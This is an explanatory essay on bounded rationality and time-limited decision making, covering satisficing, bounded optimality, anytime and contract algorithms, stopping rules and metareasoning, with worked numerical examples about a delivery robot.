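# Bounded rationality under time constraints: anytime decisions and the motive to be efficient

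## What it means to decide well with too little time

Bounded rationality is deciding well with limited time, information and computing power. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists study it. They start from the fact that working out what to do takes time, and that the world keeps changing in the meantime, which the classical theory of rational choice leaves out. Some researchers who build artificial agents also conclude that an agent under such limits has reasons to become faster, more energy-efficient and more curious.

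Suppose a delivery robot in an office building has to reach a fire door that will close in 30 seconds (the numbers are invented). It already knows a route that takes 20 seconds, so if it sets off at once, it will arrive after 20 seconds. If it spends 4 seconds comparing the nearby corridors first, it will find a route that takes 14 seconds and arrive after 18. If it spends a full minute on the whole floor plan, it will find the best route, which takes 12 seconds, but the door will have closed 30 seconds before it sets off.

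The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Computational Limits*, makes the same point about an agent that takes ten minutes to work out what was best ten minutes ago. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call such a machine "calculatively rational", meaning that it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began to deliberate. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. A *perfectly* rational agent would maximise expected utility (the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability) at every instant. They argue that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing requires computation, which takes time.

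This does not refute the classical standard. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the principle of maximising expected utility picks out acts and does not require anyone to consider every option explicitly. A robot that took the 12-second corridor out of luck or habit would have satisfied the principle. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, adds that a chess player who has a winning strategy has a decisive reason to play it, however hard it is to find. Both points are fair, but the robot has to choose between setting off now and thinking for another 4 seconds, and a standard that ignores the time thinking takes does not help it make that choice.

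### Simon and the good-enough option

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He had already argued for the idea in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which criticized economic theory's model of the chooser, "economic man". Economic man has to put a definite value on every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know either what each option will lead to or how probable each result is. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations in choices of any complexity.

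Theories of choice take some things as given and let the agent optimise over the rest. The givens are usually facts about the outside world, but Simon included the agent's own limits too, suggesting that part of what we call the environment may lie inside the organism's skin. On this view, the robot's slow planner is part of its situation, just as the closing door is.

Simon proposed replacing maximising with *satisficing*, which means going through the options until one meets a threshold, the "aspiration level", and taking it. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)*, traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book, *Administrative Behavior*. The example in the 1955 paper is a man selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable and anything above it satisfactory. The obvious objection is that he would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of Simon's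 answers was that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He then never has to choose between the two prices, but he does need a rule for when to accept an offer.

Simon used chess to estimate roughly how much work such a rule saves. He took two middle-game positions and looked sixteen moves ahead, eight for each player, which allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. By searching only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each case.

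A satisficer needs very little information. The house seller does not have to estimate what later offers might bring or what waiting for them will cost, because he accepts the first offer that meets his threshold. The result depends on where he sets that threshold, and if he sets it too high, he never sells. Russell and Subramanian grant that the best threshold, or aspiration level, can be calculated for certain problems, but they object that Simon's work produced no general method for prescribing how a limited agent should decide.

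### Good and the price of thinking

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, so real agents have an interest in reducing both. He later distinguished two types of rationality. Type I maximises expected utility and ignores the time and effort of deliberating. Type II, as Russell and Subramanian quote him, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

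Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the standard view among Bayesians, who represent rational beliefs as probabilities. On this view, information can never hurt a decision maker if getting it takes no time, effort or other resources, and any apparent exception overlooks the resources that learning used. Once these are counted, the decision maker has to balance the quality of a choice against the resources needed to reach it.

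In the robot's case, Type I rationality selects the 12-second corridor. Type II rationality compares whole packages of thinking and acting:

| Time spent thinking | Route found | Arrival at the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 seconds | second 20 |
| 4 seconds | 14 seconds | second 18 |
| 60 seconds | 12 seconds | second 72, too late |

If arriving earlier is worth anything, the 4-second package is the best choice, and the robot is right to take it even though its corridor is not the best one. A satisficing robot that accepted any route that got it through before the door closed would have left at once and also made it, but two seconds later. Whether that delay matters depends on what is on the other side.

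### Judging the action, the thinking or the program

The table's reader can see that 4 seconds of thought will turn up a 14-second corridor, but the robot can't. Finding that out would take more computation while the door keeps closing. Russell and Subramanian object to Type II rationality on these grounds, because selecting the best computation is often harder than solving the original problem, and they respond by changing what they judge.

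Judging the *action* means asking whether the robot took the best corridor. Judging the *sequence of computations* means asking whether comparing the nearby corridors for 4 seconds and then leaving was the best use of the time at this door on this occasion. Judging the *program* means asking whether, over the thousands of doors the robot will meet with one processor and one set of sensors, the rule "compare the nearby corridors, then go" does better than any other rule the machine could run.

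A good program will sometimes waste 4 seconds at a door when the known route was the best one anyway, but this shouldn't count against it if every other program wastes more. Russell and Subramanian call the program that does best on a given machine in a given environment "bounded optimal". Their reason for evaluating whole programs is practical, since programs generate both the actions and the computations, and the program is the part a designer controls. They see a parallel in ethics, where some philosophers moved from assessing single acts to assessing general policies, though for reasons mostly unrelated to the difficulty of calculation.

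Icard writes the standard as a subtraction:

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

Here π is a program, U(π) measures how well the agent does its task when it runs π, and C(π) is the penalty for running π. U and C should not count the same loss twice. If thinking makes the robot late, the lost delivery already lowers U, so C should include only other penalties, such as one for the energy the processor uses.

Someone outside the agent does this subtraction. Icard says explicitly that the agent need not consider the formula or try to achieve a high V. In some situations, any deliberation loses more value than it adds, so the program that simply acts gets the highest score. By this measure, an agent that doesn't deliberate can be the most rational one available without wanting to be.

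### Doing well and wanting to do well

Scoring high is different from having a motive, and motives come in two kinds. An *instrumental* motive is a reason to want something because it serves another goal. A robot has an instrumental motive if it works out that planning faster would get it through more doors, and plans faster for that reason. An *intrinsic* motive is a drive or reward that the agent pursues without deriving it from another goal. If an engineer rewards the robot for every second it saves, it will try to save seconds even when there is no door to reach in time. In principle, one can tell the two apart by removing the other goal. If the robot has no deliveries left and expects none, only the intrinsic motive will remain.

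But a drive can be intrinsic to the agent and exist only because it is useful. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, discuss exploration in animals in terms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Primary rewards are built in from the start, while secondary rewards become rewarding because the learner finds that they predict primary ones. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Barto and colleagues conclude that curiosity is probably not a secondary reward, and that evolution built the drive in because exploring contributed to reproductive success. That usefulness explains why animals have the drive but is no part of their own reasons for exploring. They add that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is not sharp, since rewards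 differ by degrees in how directly the rewarded behaviour bears on survival.

People mean at least three different things when they say that limits make an agent want to be efficient.

One claim is that a limited agent *benefits* from being efficient. This is an outside observer's judgement about the agent, of the kind that Icard's formula expresses, and it is the easiest claim to defend. It has exceptions, because becoming efficient also takes time and effort. For example, a robot wastes its time if it spends all night practising its route through a corridor it will never use again.

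A different claim is that a limited agent *will come to seek* efficiency. This is a prediction about the agent's motives, and it does not follow from the fact that efficiency would benefit the agent. A pocket calculator would give its answers sooner with a better chip, but it does not seek one. An agent has to acquire the motive through reasoning, learning, or selection that favours agents with the drive. It also needs some way to change how it uses its time and energy, or the motive will have no effect.

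The recommendation that a designer make the agent seek efficiency does not follow from the benefit alone either. The designer could instead write a faster program and leave the agent's motives as they are. A built-in drive to save seconds might also lead the robot to skip a necessary step, such as checking for people in the corridor.

Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues (2013) make the most direct case for these motives, but they make three different claims about them. Their title, *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious*, presents the motives as a fact about such machines. They argue mainly that the motives are useful, because time and energy that a machine saves on today's task are available for tomorrow's. They conclude that designers should implement the drive to improve as an intrinsic motivation, which would hardly be necessary if the title were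 true of every limited machine.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

Mathematical theory mainly concerns the benefit of being efficient. Its results are conditional, as Icard stresses. They show that a way of proceeding is the best an agent can do, given a particular standard for what it means for things to go well and particular limits on the agent. Such a proof can be correct without showing whether any actual agent will acquire a motive to be efficient.

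Researchers can test the designer's question in a small simulation. Barto and colleagues search a large set of possible reward functions for the one that leads a simulated learner to eat the most food in its lifetime. If the best function rewards the learner for something besides eating, then a built-in motive helps it eat more in that simulated world. The learner did not develop the motive by itself, because the experimenters chose the world and the candidate rewards, and a search program selected the best one. As a model of evolution, though, the search is relevant to the prediction because it shows one way selection could produce a drive.

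A working system with a real clock and finite memory can prove that a design is buildable, which has some value in a field where many designs exist only on paper. But researchers would want to run the system again on the same tasks with its drive for efficiency switched off before crediting its success to that drive.

Of the four, only experiments with people study agents whose motives nobody designed. They can show how far actual behaviour departs from the ideal, and whether a model that includes limits predicts it better. *Resource-Rational Models of Human Goal Pursuit* (2021) found that people pursued goals in a changing environment much less efficiently than an optimal agent would. Motives are harder to identify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have long been content with models in which people behave *as if* they were maximising something, whatever goes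 on in their heads. A model that counts effort against each option may likewise predict people's choices very well without describing their motives. Someone who takes a shortcut may be trying to save effort or may simply be in the habit of going that way, and the choice looks the same in both cases.

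## Anytime algorithms and the rule for when to stop thinking

The robot at the fire door can stop thinking after 4 seconds only if it has a usable route by then. Many programs produce no answer until they finish, including MYCIN, an early expert system that advised doctors on infectious diseases. Schut and Wooldridge (2001) point out in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* that when it takes 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN cannot reach a decision sooner, although a physician often has to act on the first signs of bacterial growth.

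Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, described a kind of program suited to such situations and called it an anytime algorithm. Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the objects sometimes come close together and the factory may speed up the belt. A program that always took the same time would have no answer ready in busy periods and would waste the spare time in quiet ones.

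Dean and Boddy wanted procedures that the robot could pause and resume with almost no overhead, that would return some answer whenever it stopped them, and whose answers would improve in a well-behaved way with time. They called these *anytime algorithms*. A familiar example is the usual method for finding a square root by hand. For the square root of 2, the method starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly replaces the guess with the average of the guess and 2 divided by the guess. This gives 1.5, 1.4167, then 1.41422. Each answer is usable, and each improvement is smaller than the one before.

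Eric Horvitz developed a model called "flexible computation", which Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) describe in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* as essentially identical to that of anytime algorithms. His annotated bibliography, *Bounded optimality*, traces the goal of bounded optimality to a paper he gave in 1987, some years before Russell and Subramanian wrote about it. Horvitz also introduced the *value of computation*, the quantity that later work tries to maximise. It is the expected improvement in the decision from a computation, minus the loss from the time and other resources the computation uses.

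### Performance profiles

To decide how long to run an anytime algorithm, one needs to know its *performance profile*, which gives the expected quality of its answer as a function of running time. Engineers usually get this profile by running the algorithm on many sample problems and recording the quality of the answer at regular intervals.

Dean and Boddy distinguish profiles by their shape. MYCIN's is a step, because the procedure gives no answer until it finishes and the answer doesn't improve afterwards. Other profiles rise in a straight line, either indefinitely or up to a ceiling. The most important shape for what follows shows *diminishing returns*, where quality keeps rising but each second adds no more than the one before. Dean and Boddy grant that a step does well when the time available hardly varies and the robot seldom has anything else to think about, because the designer can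 then fit the program to the usual time.

### An anytime search for a route

A\* search is the standard method for finding a shortest route. It keeps a list of the junctions it has reached and always extends the search from the one with the lowest g + h, where g is the travel time from the start to that junction and h is an estimate of the time from there to the goal. If h never overestimates, A\* finds the best route, but it may examine many junctions before it returns any route.

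*Tuning the Hyperparameters of Anytime Planning* (Bhatia, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) describes an anytime version called *anytime weighted A\**, which multiplies the estimate h by a weight w and ranks junctions by g + w·h. A high weight favours junctions that look close to the goal, so the search tends to reach the goal sooner, but by a route that may not be the best. It then keeps looking for better routes.

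The robot's three routes to the fire door illustrate this. Suppose one goes through the lobby, one through the kitchen and one through the archive. Let h be the time the robot would need if it could drive straight through the walls, and let the weight be 3. All times are in seconds, and the numbers are again invented.

| Junction | g: time to get there | h: estimated time left | g + 3h | Actual time left |
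|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 8 | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| Kitchen | 6 | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| Archive | 5 | 7 | 26 | 7 |

The lobby has the lowest score, so the search tries it first. A glass wall forces a detour, and the route takes 8 + 12 = 20 seconds. The robot could leave now, and it can also calculate how much slower this route might be than the best one. The unweighted g + h is 12 for both the kitchen and the archive. Because h never overestimates, no route through either can take less than 12 seconds, so this route takes at most 20/12, or about 1.67, times as long as the best one.

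The search goes on to the kitchen and finds a 14-second route, which takes at most 1.17 times as long as the best. Then it moves to the archive and finds a 12-second route. No remaining junction could lead to a shorter one, so this route must be the best and the search ends.

With only three junctions, ordinary A\* would be about as quick, but the weight is useful on maps with thousands. Anytime Repairing A\*, a related method, starts with a high weight and lowers it in stages, reusing much of its earlier work at each stage.

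### When another second is no longer worth it

Let V be the value of a perfect answer, Q(t) the quality of the answer after t seconds on a scale from 0 to 1, and c the cost of each second. An agent that thinks for t seconds and then acts gets

V·Q(t) − c·t

A little more thinking adds value at the rate V·Q′(t), where Q′(t) is the slope of the profile, and costs c per second. The agent should go on as long as the gain is larger than the cost and stop when

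V·Q′(t) = c

This rule depends on diminishing returns. If each further moment of thinking improves the decision no more than the last, then once the improvement is smaller than the loss from delay, it will stay smaller, and the agent loses nothing by stopping.

In an invented example, V = 100 and Q(t) = 1 − exp(−t/10), a profile that rises steeply and then flattens out. The gain from thinking is 10·exp(−t/10) per second. Setting this equal to c gives a stopping time of 10·ln(10/c) seconds.

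| Cost per second | Stop after | Value of the answer | Cost of the time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.1 seconds | 80 | 32.2 | 47.8 |
| 5 | 6.9 seconds | 50 | 34.7 | 15.3 |
| 10 or more | 0 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When each second of thinking subtracts 5 from the value of the result instead of 2, the agent should settle for an answer worth 50, even though it could have reached one worth 80 by thinking longer. When each second subtracts 10 or more, even the first moment of thinking doesn't add more value than it subtracts, so the agent should act immediately on whatever answer it has.

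The same calculation shows how much a limited agent would gain from a faster processor. Doubling the processor's speed changes the profile to 1 − exp(−t/5). If each second of thinking subtracts 2 points, the best net value rises from 47.8 to 67.0. If each second subtracts 5 points, it rises from 15.3 to 40.3. In the second case, the agent should still think for 6.9 seconds, so the whole gain comes from a better answer. The extra speed is therefore worth 19 to 25 points per problem here, although nothing in the stopping rule makes the agent seek a faster processor.

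### Deadlines and slow losses

Different kinds of time pressure call for different stopping rules. In the simplest case, each second of delay reduces the value of the result by the same amount. According to his bibliography, Horvitz analysed decisions under urgency, deadlines and uncertain deadlines in a 1988 paper, and in 1991 he and Geoffrey Rutledge studied how to assess and represent values that change with time in high-stakes emergencies.

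When a *known deadline* is the only reason to stop thinking, the agent should run the algorithm until the last moment that still leaves time to act. With the profile from the first example and 20 seconds to think, it would get an answer worth 86.5. In the fire door example, finding a shorter route also lets the robot leave later. It has to set off by second 10 if it takes the 20-second route, but it can wait until second 16 if it has found the 14-second route.

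With an *uncertain deadline*, the agent risks losing the opportunity while it thinks. Suppose the opportunity has the same chance of vanishing in each second that it remains, and lasts 20 seconds on average. The expected value of stopping after t seconds is the value of the answer times the probability that the opportunity is still there, or 100·Q(t)·exp(−t/20). This peaks at 38.5 when t is 11.0 seconds. If an alarm sounds just before the opportunity ends and acting takes no time, the agent can think until the alarm and then act on the answer it has, for an average value of 66.7. An anytime algorithm is most useful in this case because the agent does not need to know when the alarm will come, only to have an answer ready when it does.

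In cases of *gradual loss*, such as a patient who slowly gets worse, each second of delay adds to the loss. Hansen and Zilberstein call a problem *time-separable* if this loss can simply be subtracted from the value of the answer, as c·t was above. The loss need not grow at a constant rate, but it can't depend on how good the answer is. The uncertain deadline fails this condition because an agent that misses it loses the whole answer, so the loss is larger when the answer is better. In that case, the agent should stop when the *percentage* gain in quality per second equals the chance per second of losing everything.

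### Procedures that need their allowance in advance

A *contract algorithm* must be given its time allowance before it starts, and it may return nothing useful if the agent interrupts it before the allowance is up. In return, it can fit its method to the time available. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate this advantage with two runs of weighted A\* on one problem. A weight of 2.0 gives the better route at an early deadline, but 1.5 does at a later one, so a program given the deadline in advance can use the right weight.

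An agent that has a contract algorithm but doesn't know its deadline can run the algorithm repeatedly, allowing more time for each run, and keep the latest finished answer. Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, proposed doubling the time with each run (1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on). They showed that if the agent is interrupted at any point after the first second, its last finished run was given at least a quarter of the elapsed time.

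The run with an allowance of 2<sup>k</sup> seconds finishes after 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>k</sup> = 2<sup>k+1</sup> − 1 seconds, and the next run finishes at 2<sup>k+2</sup> − 1 seconds. The worst time for an interruption is just before that next run finishes, when the agent still has only the answer from the 2<sup>k</sup>-second run. Even then, the elapsed time is less than 2<sup>k+2</sup> seconds, which is four times that run's allowance.

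For example, the runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds are all finished by second 31, and the 32-second run finishes at second 63. If the interruption comes at second 62.9, the agent has to use the answer from the 16-second run, and the ratio of elapsed time to the length of that run is 62.9/16, or 3.93. If the interruption came just after second 31, the ratio would be a little under two.

Doubling gives a lower worst ratio than any other fixed multiplier. If each allowance is r times the one before, the worst ratio approaches r²/(r − 1), which has its minimum of 4 at r = 2. Multiplying by 1.5 or by 3 gives 4.5. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved the stronger result that no sequence of allowances can guarantee a ratio below 4 on a single processor. They also worked out the best sequence for an agent that knows how likely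 each deadline is.

The guarantee is about time, and the resulting loss of quality depends on the profile. If a contract algorithm has the profile from the first example, not knowing the deadline lowers quality most when time is short. An interruption at second 6.9 leaves the agent with the 2-second answer, worth 18, while a single contract for the whole time would have produced one worth 50. At second 62.9, the agent has an answer worth 80 instead of nearly 100.

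### Sharing time among tasks and modules

The robot at the conveyor belt often has several objects to classify at once and has to decide which to think about. When the tasks are independent and their profiles show diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy's method works backwards from the last deadline and gives each slice of time to the task that would gain most from it.

Suppose two objects are equally important and have the same profile, but one reaches the end of the belt after 8 seconds and the other after 10. Only the later object can use the last 2 seconds, so the robot assigns those first. It then gives the earlier object 2 of the first 8 seconds to match, and splits the remaining 6 evenly, so each object gets 5 seconds. If the robot had split the first 8 seconds equally, the earlier object would have got 4 seconds and the later one 6. With diminishing returns, that is a worse division,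 because the earlier object's fifth second is worth more than the later object's sixth.

Modules that depend on each other need a different method, because how good a route is depends on how good the map is. In *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, Zilberstein (1994) *compiles* the modules, which means working out the best way to divide each possible total time among them and storing the results before the robot is switched on. Suppose a robot uses a vision module to build a map and then plans a route on it, and that the quality of the result is the map quality multiplied by the planning quality, both given below (the figures are invented, like the earlier ones).

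| Seconds given to the module | Quality of the map | Quality of the planning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

With 10 seconds in total, the robot should spend 4 on vision and 6 on planning, which gives 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. Spending 6 on vision and 4 on planning gives 0.50. With 6 seconds in total, it should spend 2 on vision and 4 on planning. The best time for vision therefore depends on the total, which the robot has to know before it begins.

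The combined system is thus a contract algorithm, even if each module is an anytime algorithm on its own. If the 10-second schedule were interrupted in its third second, the robot would have half a map and no route. Russell and Zilberstein's doubling method can make the system interruptible again, but it requires the extra time derived earlier.

### Checking progress along the way

The methods so far fix the running time in advance. Hansen and Zilberstein call this *fixed allocation* and consider it adequate when there is little doubt about how fast the answer will improve. Often, though, the rate of improvement is very uncertain. The same search may find an excellent route almost at once in one building and make slow progress in the next. An agent that checks its progress can stop early in the first and keep searching in the second.

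Suppose that after 5 seconds the agent's answer will be worth either 90 or 30 points, with equal probability. Another 5 seconds would raise 90 to 92, or 30 to 80. Each second used reduces the net value by 2 points. Always stopping after 5 seconds gives an average net value of 60 − 10 = 50, and always running for 10 gives 86 − 20 = 66. If the agent checks the answer at 5 seconds, it will stop when the answer is worth 90, for a net value of 80, and continue when it is worth 30, for a net value of 60. The average is 70, which is 4 points better than always running for 10 seconds. If checking itself reduces the net value by more than 4 points, perhaps because it ties up the processor, the agent should run for 10 seconds without checking.

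Hansen and Zilberstein replace the simple profile with one that gives the probability of each later quality, given the present quality and the extra running time. The easiest way to use it is a *myopic* rule, under which the agent stops at a check unless the expected gain from one more step outweighs the loss from the delay. They prove that this rule is optimal if checking takes no appreciable time, the expected gain never rises as the answer gets better, and the loss from each extra second never falls as time passes.

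The myopic rule fails when a search makes no progress for a while and then improves a lot. Say the answer is worth 40 now, will still be worth 40 after one second and will be worth 80 after two, but each second of thinking subtracts 5. One more second would lose 5 points, so a myopic agent stops with 40. Two more seconds would have given it 70. This also happens in practice, as Horvitz and Jack Breese found that one of their algorithms for calculating probabilities had a profile of this shape.

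Hansen and Zilberstein's remedy is *dynamic programming*, which solves a series of decisions by starting from the last one. At the maximum running time, the agent has to stop, so the value of every possible answer at that point is fixed. One step earlier, it can compare stopping now with the average value of going on, and so on back to the start. In symbols, if U(q, t) is the value of acting on an answer of quality q at time t, the value of being in that position is

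W(q, t) = max { U(q, t), Σ Pr(q′ | q, Δt) · W(q′, t + Δt) }

The sum runs over every quality q′ the answer might have after another step of length Δt. The designer does this calculation beforehand and gives the agent a table with "stop" or "continue" for each combination of quality and time. With 100 levels of quality and 50 time steps, the calculation takes roughly 500,000 operations, and afterwards the agent only has to look up the entry for its current quality and time.

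If each check lowers utility by C, the table must specify both how much longer to run and whether to check at the end of that time or stop and act without checking. The calculation is the same except that it subtracts C for every check. An agent following this policy may check often when a good time to stop is near and rarely otherwise.

The policy is provably the best as long as future progress depends only on the quality of the present answer. This is a strong condition, because it ignores how the search reached that answer. If two searches have both found a 14-second route, one by improving steadily and the other after being stuck for a minute, the method predicts the same future progress for both.

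### Learning when to stop

In *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms*, Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein (2020) used reinforcement learning instead of the profile to determine when to stop. At intervals, the learner received the quality of the current answer and the time used so far, and chose to stop or continue. If it continued, its reward was the resulting change in the answer's value, minus a penalty for the extra time.

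The test problems were planning the shortest tour of 40 to 90 cities, scheduling jobs on machines, assigning facilities to locations, and finding a safe path for a simulated mobile robot in an office or a mine. Each learner practised on 5,000 random problems. The experimenters compared the learners with Hansen and Zilberstein's dynamic programming, which used a profile compiled from 2,000 random problems. They measured how much of the achievable value each method lost on average over 100 problems of each type.

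Some learners stored a separate estimate for each combination of quality and time in a table. Others used a smooth function built from waves (a Fourier basis), so experience with one combination also changed the estimates for similar ones. The ranges below cover the different problem sizes or maps and two learning rules.

| Problem | Dynamic programming | Learners with a table | Learners with a smooth function |
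|---|---|---|---|
| City tours | 9.0–15.3% lost | 8.6–26.4% lost | 2.3–6.8% lost |
| Job scheduling | 2.5–5.5% lost | 14.4–18.3% lost | 1.4–2.8% lost |
| Facility assignment | 4.3–7.1% lost | 3.4–4.4% lost | 0.4–1.2% lost |
| Robot paths | 10.6–12.0% lost | 3.6–6.7% lost | 2.3–3.4% lost |

The learners with a smooth function had the lower average loss on every problem, though on the smallest scheduling problem one of them was ahead by less than 0.1 percentage points. The learners with a table did worse than dynamic programming on nearly all the tour and scheduling problems. The benefit of learning therefore depended heavily on how the learner generalised. Svegliato and colleagues write that dynamic programming lost more than 10% on most problems, but their figures show this for only 7 of the 15.

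The experimenters attribute the advantage to the learners' focus on situations that actually arise. It may also have come from having two and a half times as many practice problems, or from being able to take elapsed time into account when predicting progress, whereas the profile that Hansen and Zilberstein define predicts it from current quality alone. The experiment does show that an agent can learn a good stopping policy without anyone first measuring its profile. When the experimenters changed the number of cities, the learners with a smooth function adapted within 1,000 problems, while the older method would have needed a new profile.

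Bhatia and colleagues' system can also change the algorithm's settings while it runs, such as the weight in weighted A\*, and they report that this improved performance in route search and robot motion planning. This gives the agent some control over how it thinks as well as for how long, but the designers still supply the reward that makes the agent use that control.

### What the agent has to be given

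The classical theory assumes a profile that stays accurate. According to Svegliato and colleagues, this requires enough time to compile the profile beforehand, fixed algorithm settings, a known and unchanging mix of problems, and stable processor and memory conditions. A robot that moves to a new building or starts another program in the background violates at least one of these conditions. Dean and Boddy also leave out the time needed for scheduling because they consider it negligible when there are few events, but deciding how to decide can itself take considerable time.

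An agent that learns when to stop doesn't need a profile, but it still has to measure the quality of its answer. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that judging a tour of cities by its length can mislead, since the shortest tour may be 100 for one set of cities and 250 for another. A tour of length 260 would be terrible in the first case and nearly perfect in the second. It is better to measure how close the tour is to the best possible one, but an agent that knew the best tour would not have to search. Svegliato and colleagues therefore used a lower bound, a length that no tour could beat, much as the robot used its figure of 12 seconds at the fire door. If the bound is far below the length of the best tour, a very good answer looks mediocre and the agent searches for too long.

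Finally, someone has to set the cost of time. In the learning experiment, the researchers deliberately chose one at which neither stopping immediately nor running to the end would be best. An agent with a future of its own would have to work out the cost from what else it could do with the time. In the first example, an agent that believes the cost is 2 per second when it is really 5 will think for 16.1 seconds and end up with a net value of −0.5, slightly worse than if it had not thought at all. The opposite mistake does less harm. An agent that believes the cost is 5 per second when it is really 2 will stop after 6.9 seconds and get 36.1 instead of 47.8.

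## The cost of deciding how to decide

An agent can use the stopping rule for anytime algorithms to decide how long to run a procedure it has already picked. But it usually has several computations to choose from. The robot at the fire door can study the kitchen route, study the archive route or drive off. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the theory its usual form in 1991. As Schut and Wooldridge describe it, the agent always has a default action, the one that looks best so far, and at each moment it either takes that action or runs a computation that might change which action looks best.

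### What a computation is worth

In this theory, the *value of a computation* S is its expected benefit minus its time cost:

V(S) = E[U(α<sub>S</sub>) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

Here α is the default action, α<sub>S</sub> is the action the agent would choose after computation S, and TC(|S|) is the loss from a delay as long as S. The agent compares the two actions using what it knows after the computation.

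Suppose the robot has to choose between two corridors (the numbers are invented). The familiar one is worth 50 points. The other is worth 80 if it is clear and 10 if the cleaners have blocked it. These two cases are equally likely, so the other corridor is worth 45 on average and the familiar one is the default. The only computation the robot can run is analysing a camera image that shows whether the other corridor is clear. This takes 3 seconds, and each second of delay subtracts 2 points.

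Half the time, the robot will find that the corridor is clear, switch to it and gain 30 points. The other half, it will keep to its default and gain nothing. The average gain is 15 points and the delay subtracts 6, so the computation is worth 9 points and the robot should run it.

If the other corridor were worth at most 48 points, no result could change the robot's choice, so the computation would be worth −6 however much the robot learned about the cleaners. But bad news about the default can be valuable. If a computation showed that the familiar corridor was worth only 20 points, the robot could gain 25 by switching to the one worth 45.

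Russell and Wefald's ideal agent keeps running the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then acts. This is hard because most computations don't settle the decision by themselves. In Schut and Wooldridge's example, a chief executive who is thinking of closing factories can run a rough simulation first, and may run a more detailed one if the result is unclear. The rough simulation's value therefore depends on what she will do afterwards. *Learning to select computations* (2017) accordingly redefines a computation's value as the expected improvement from running it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. To calculate this value exactly, the agent needs the best plan for all the later computations.

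### Stopping one step too soon

Russell and Wefald avoided this with two shortcuts. Their agent considers single computations instead of sequences, and it values each one as if it had to act immediately afterwards. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) call this the myopic policy and warn that it tends to stop computing too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation.

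One of their examples, restated for a robot, shows how this happens. Suppose the lift gets the robot to its delivery on time half the time. A ramp works either one time in three or two times in three, and the robot considers both rates equally likely. It can simulate trips up the ramp, and each simulated trip succeeds at the ramp's true rate. An on-time delivery earns 100 points, and each simulation subtracts 0.5. The robot's estimate for the ramp depends only on how many more successes than failures it has seen.

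| Successes minus failures | Estimated value of the ramp | Value of the lift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.0 | 50 |
| 1 | 55.6 | 50 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 50 |
| −1 | 44.4 | 50 |

Suppose the first simulated trip succeeds, so the ramp looks better by 5.6 points. If the next one also succeeds, the robot will still choose the ramp. If it fails, the two options will be tied and the robot will gain nothing by switching. One more simulation therefore can't improve the decision, so a myopic robot stops. But two failures in a row would make the lift look better by 5.6 points. This happens with probability 2/9, so a robot that is ready to run a third simulation after a failure gains 1.2 points on average and loses about 0.7 to the simulations.

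With this penalty, the best policy is to keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two. It averages 53.2 points, compared with 52.3 for the myopic policy. The difference is small, but the best policy has no fixed limit on how many simulations it runs. After each pair of simulations, there is a 4/9 chance that successes and failures are equal again (Hay and colleagues print 1/3), so the robot is still undecided after ten simulations about 1.7% of the time.

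Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic policy runs another computation, the best policy would too, so the myopic policy can stop too early but never too late. They also prove that the best policy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing the ramp's true success rate would be worth 8.3 points here, so the limit is about 17 simulations, while the best policy's actual average is 3.6.

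Giving each computation its own score and always running the one with the highest score can also fail, as Hay and colleagues show with an example. One action is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, another is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Finding out the exact value of either uncertain action lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the third action's value is very low, the agent should investigate the first action. If the third is worth 1, the agent should investigate the second, because it can take the third if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25. The value of the third action therefore affects which computation is best, even though neither computation provides any information about that action.

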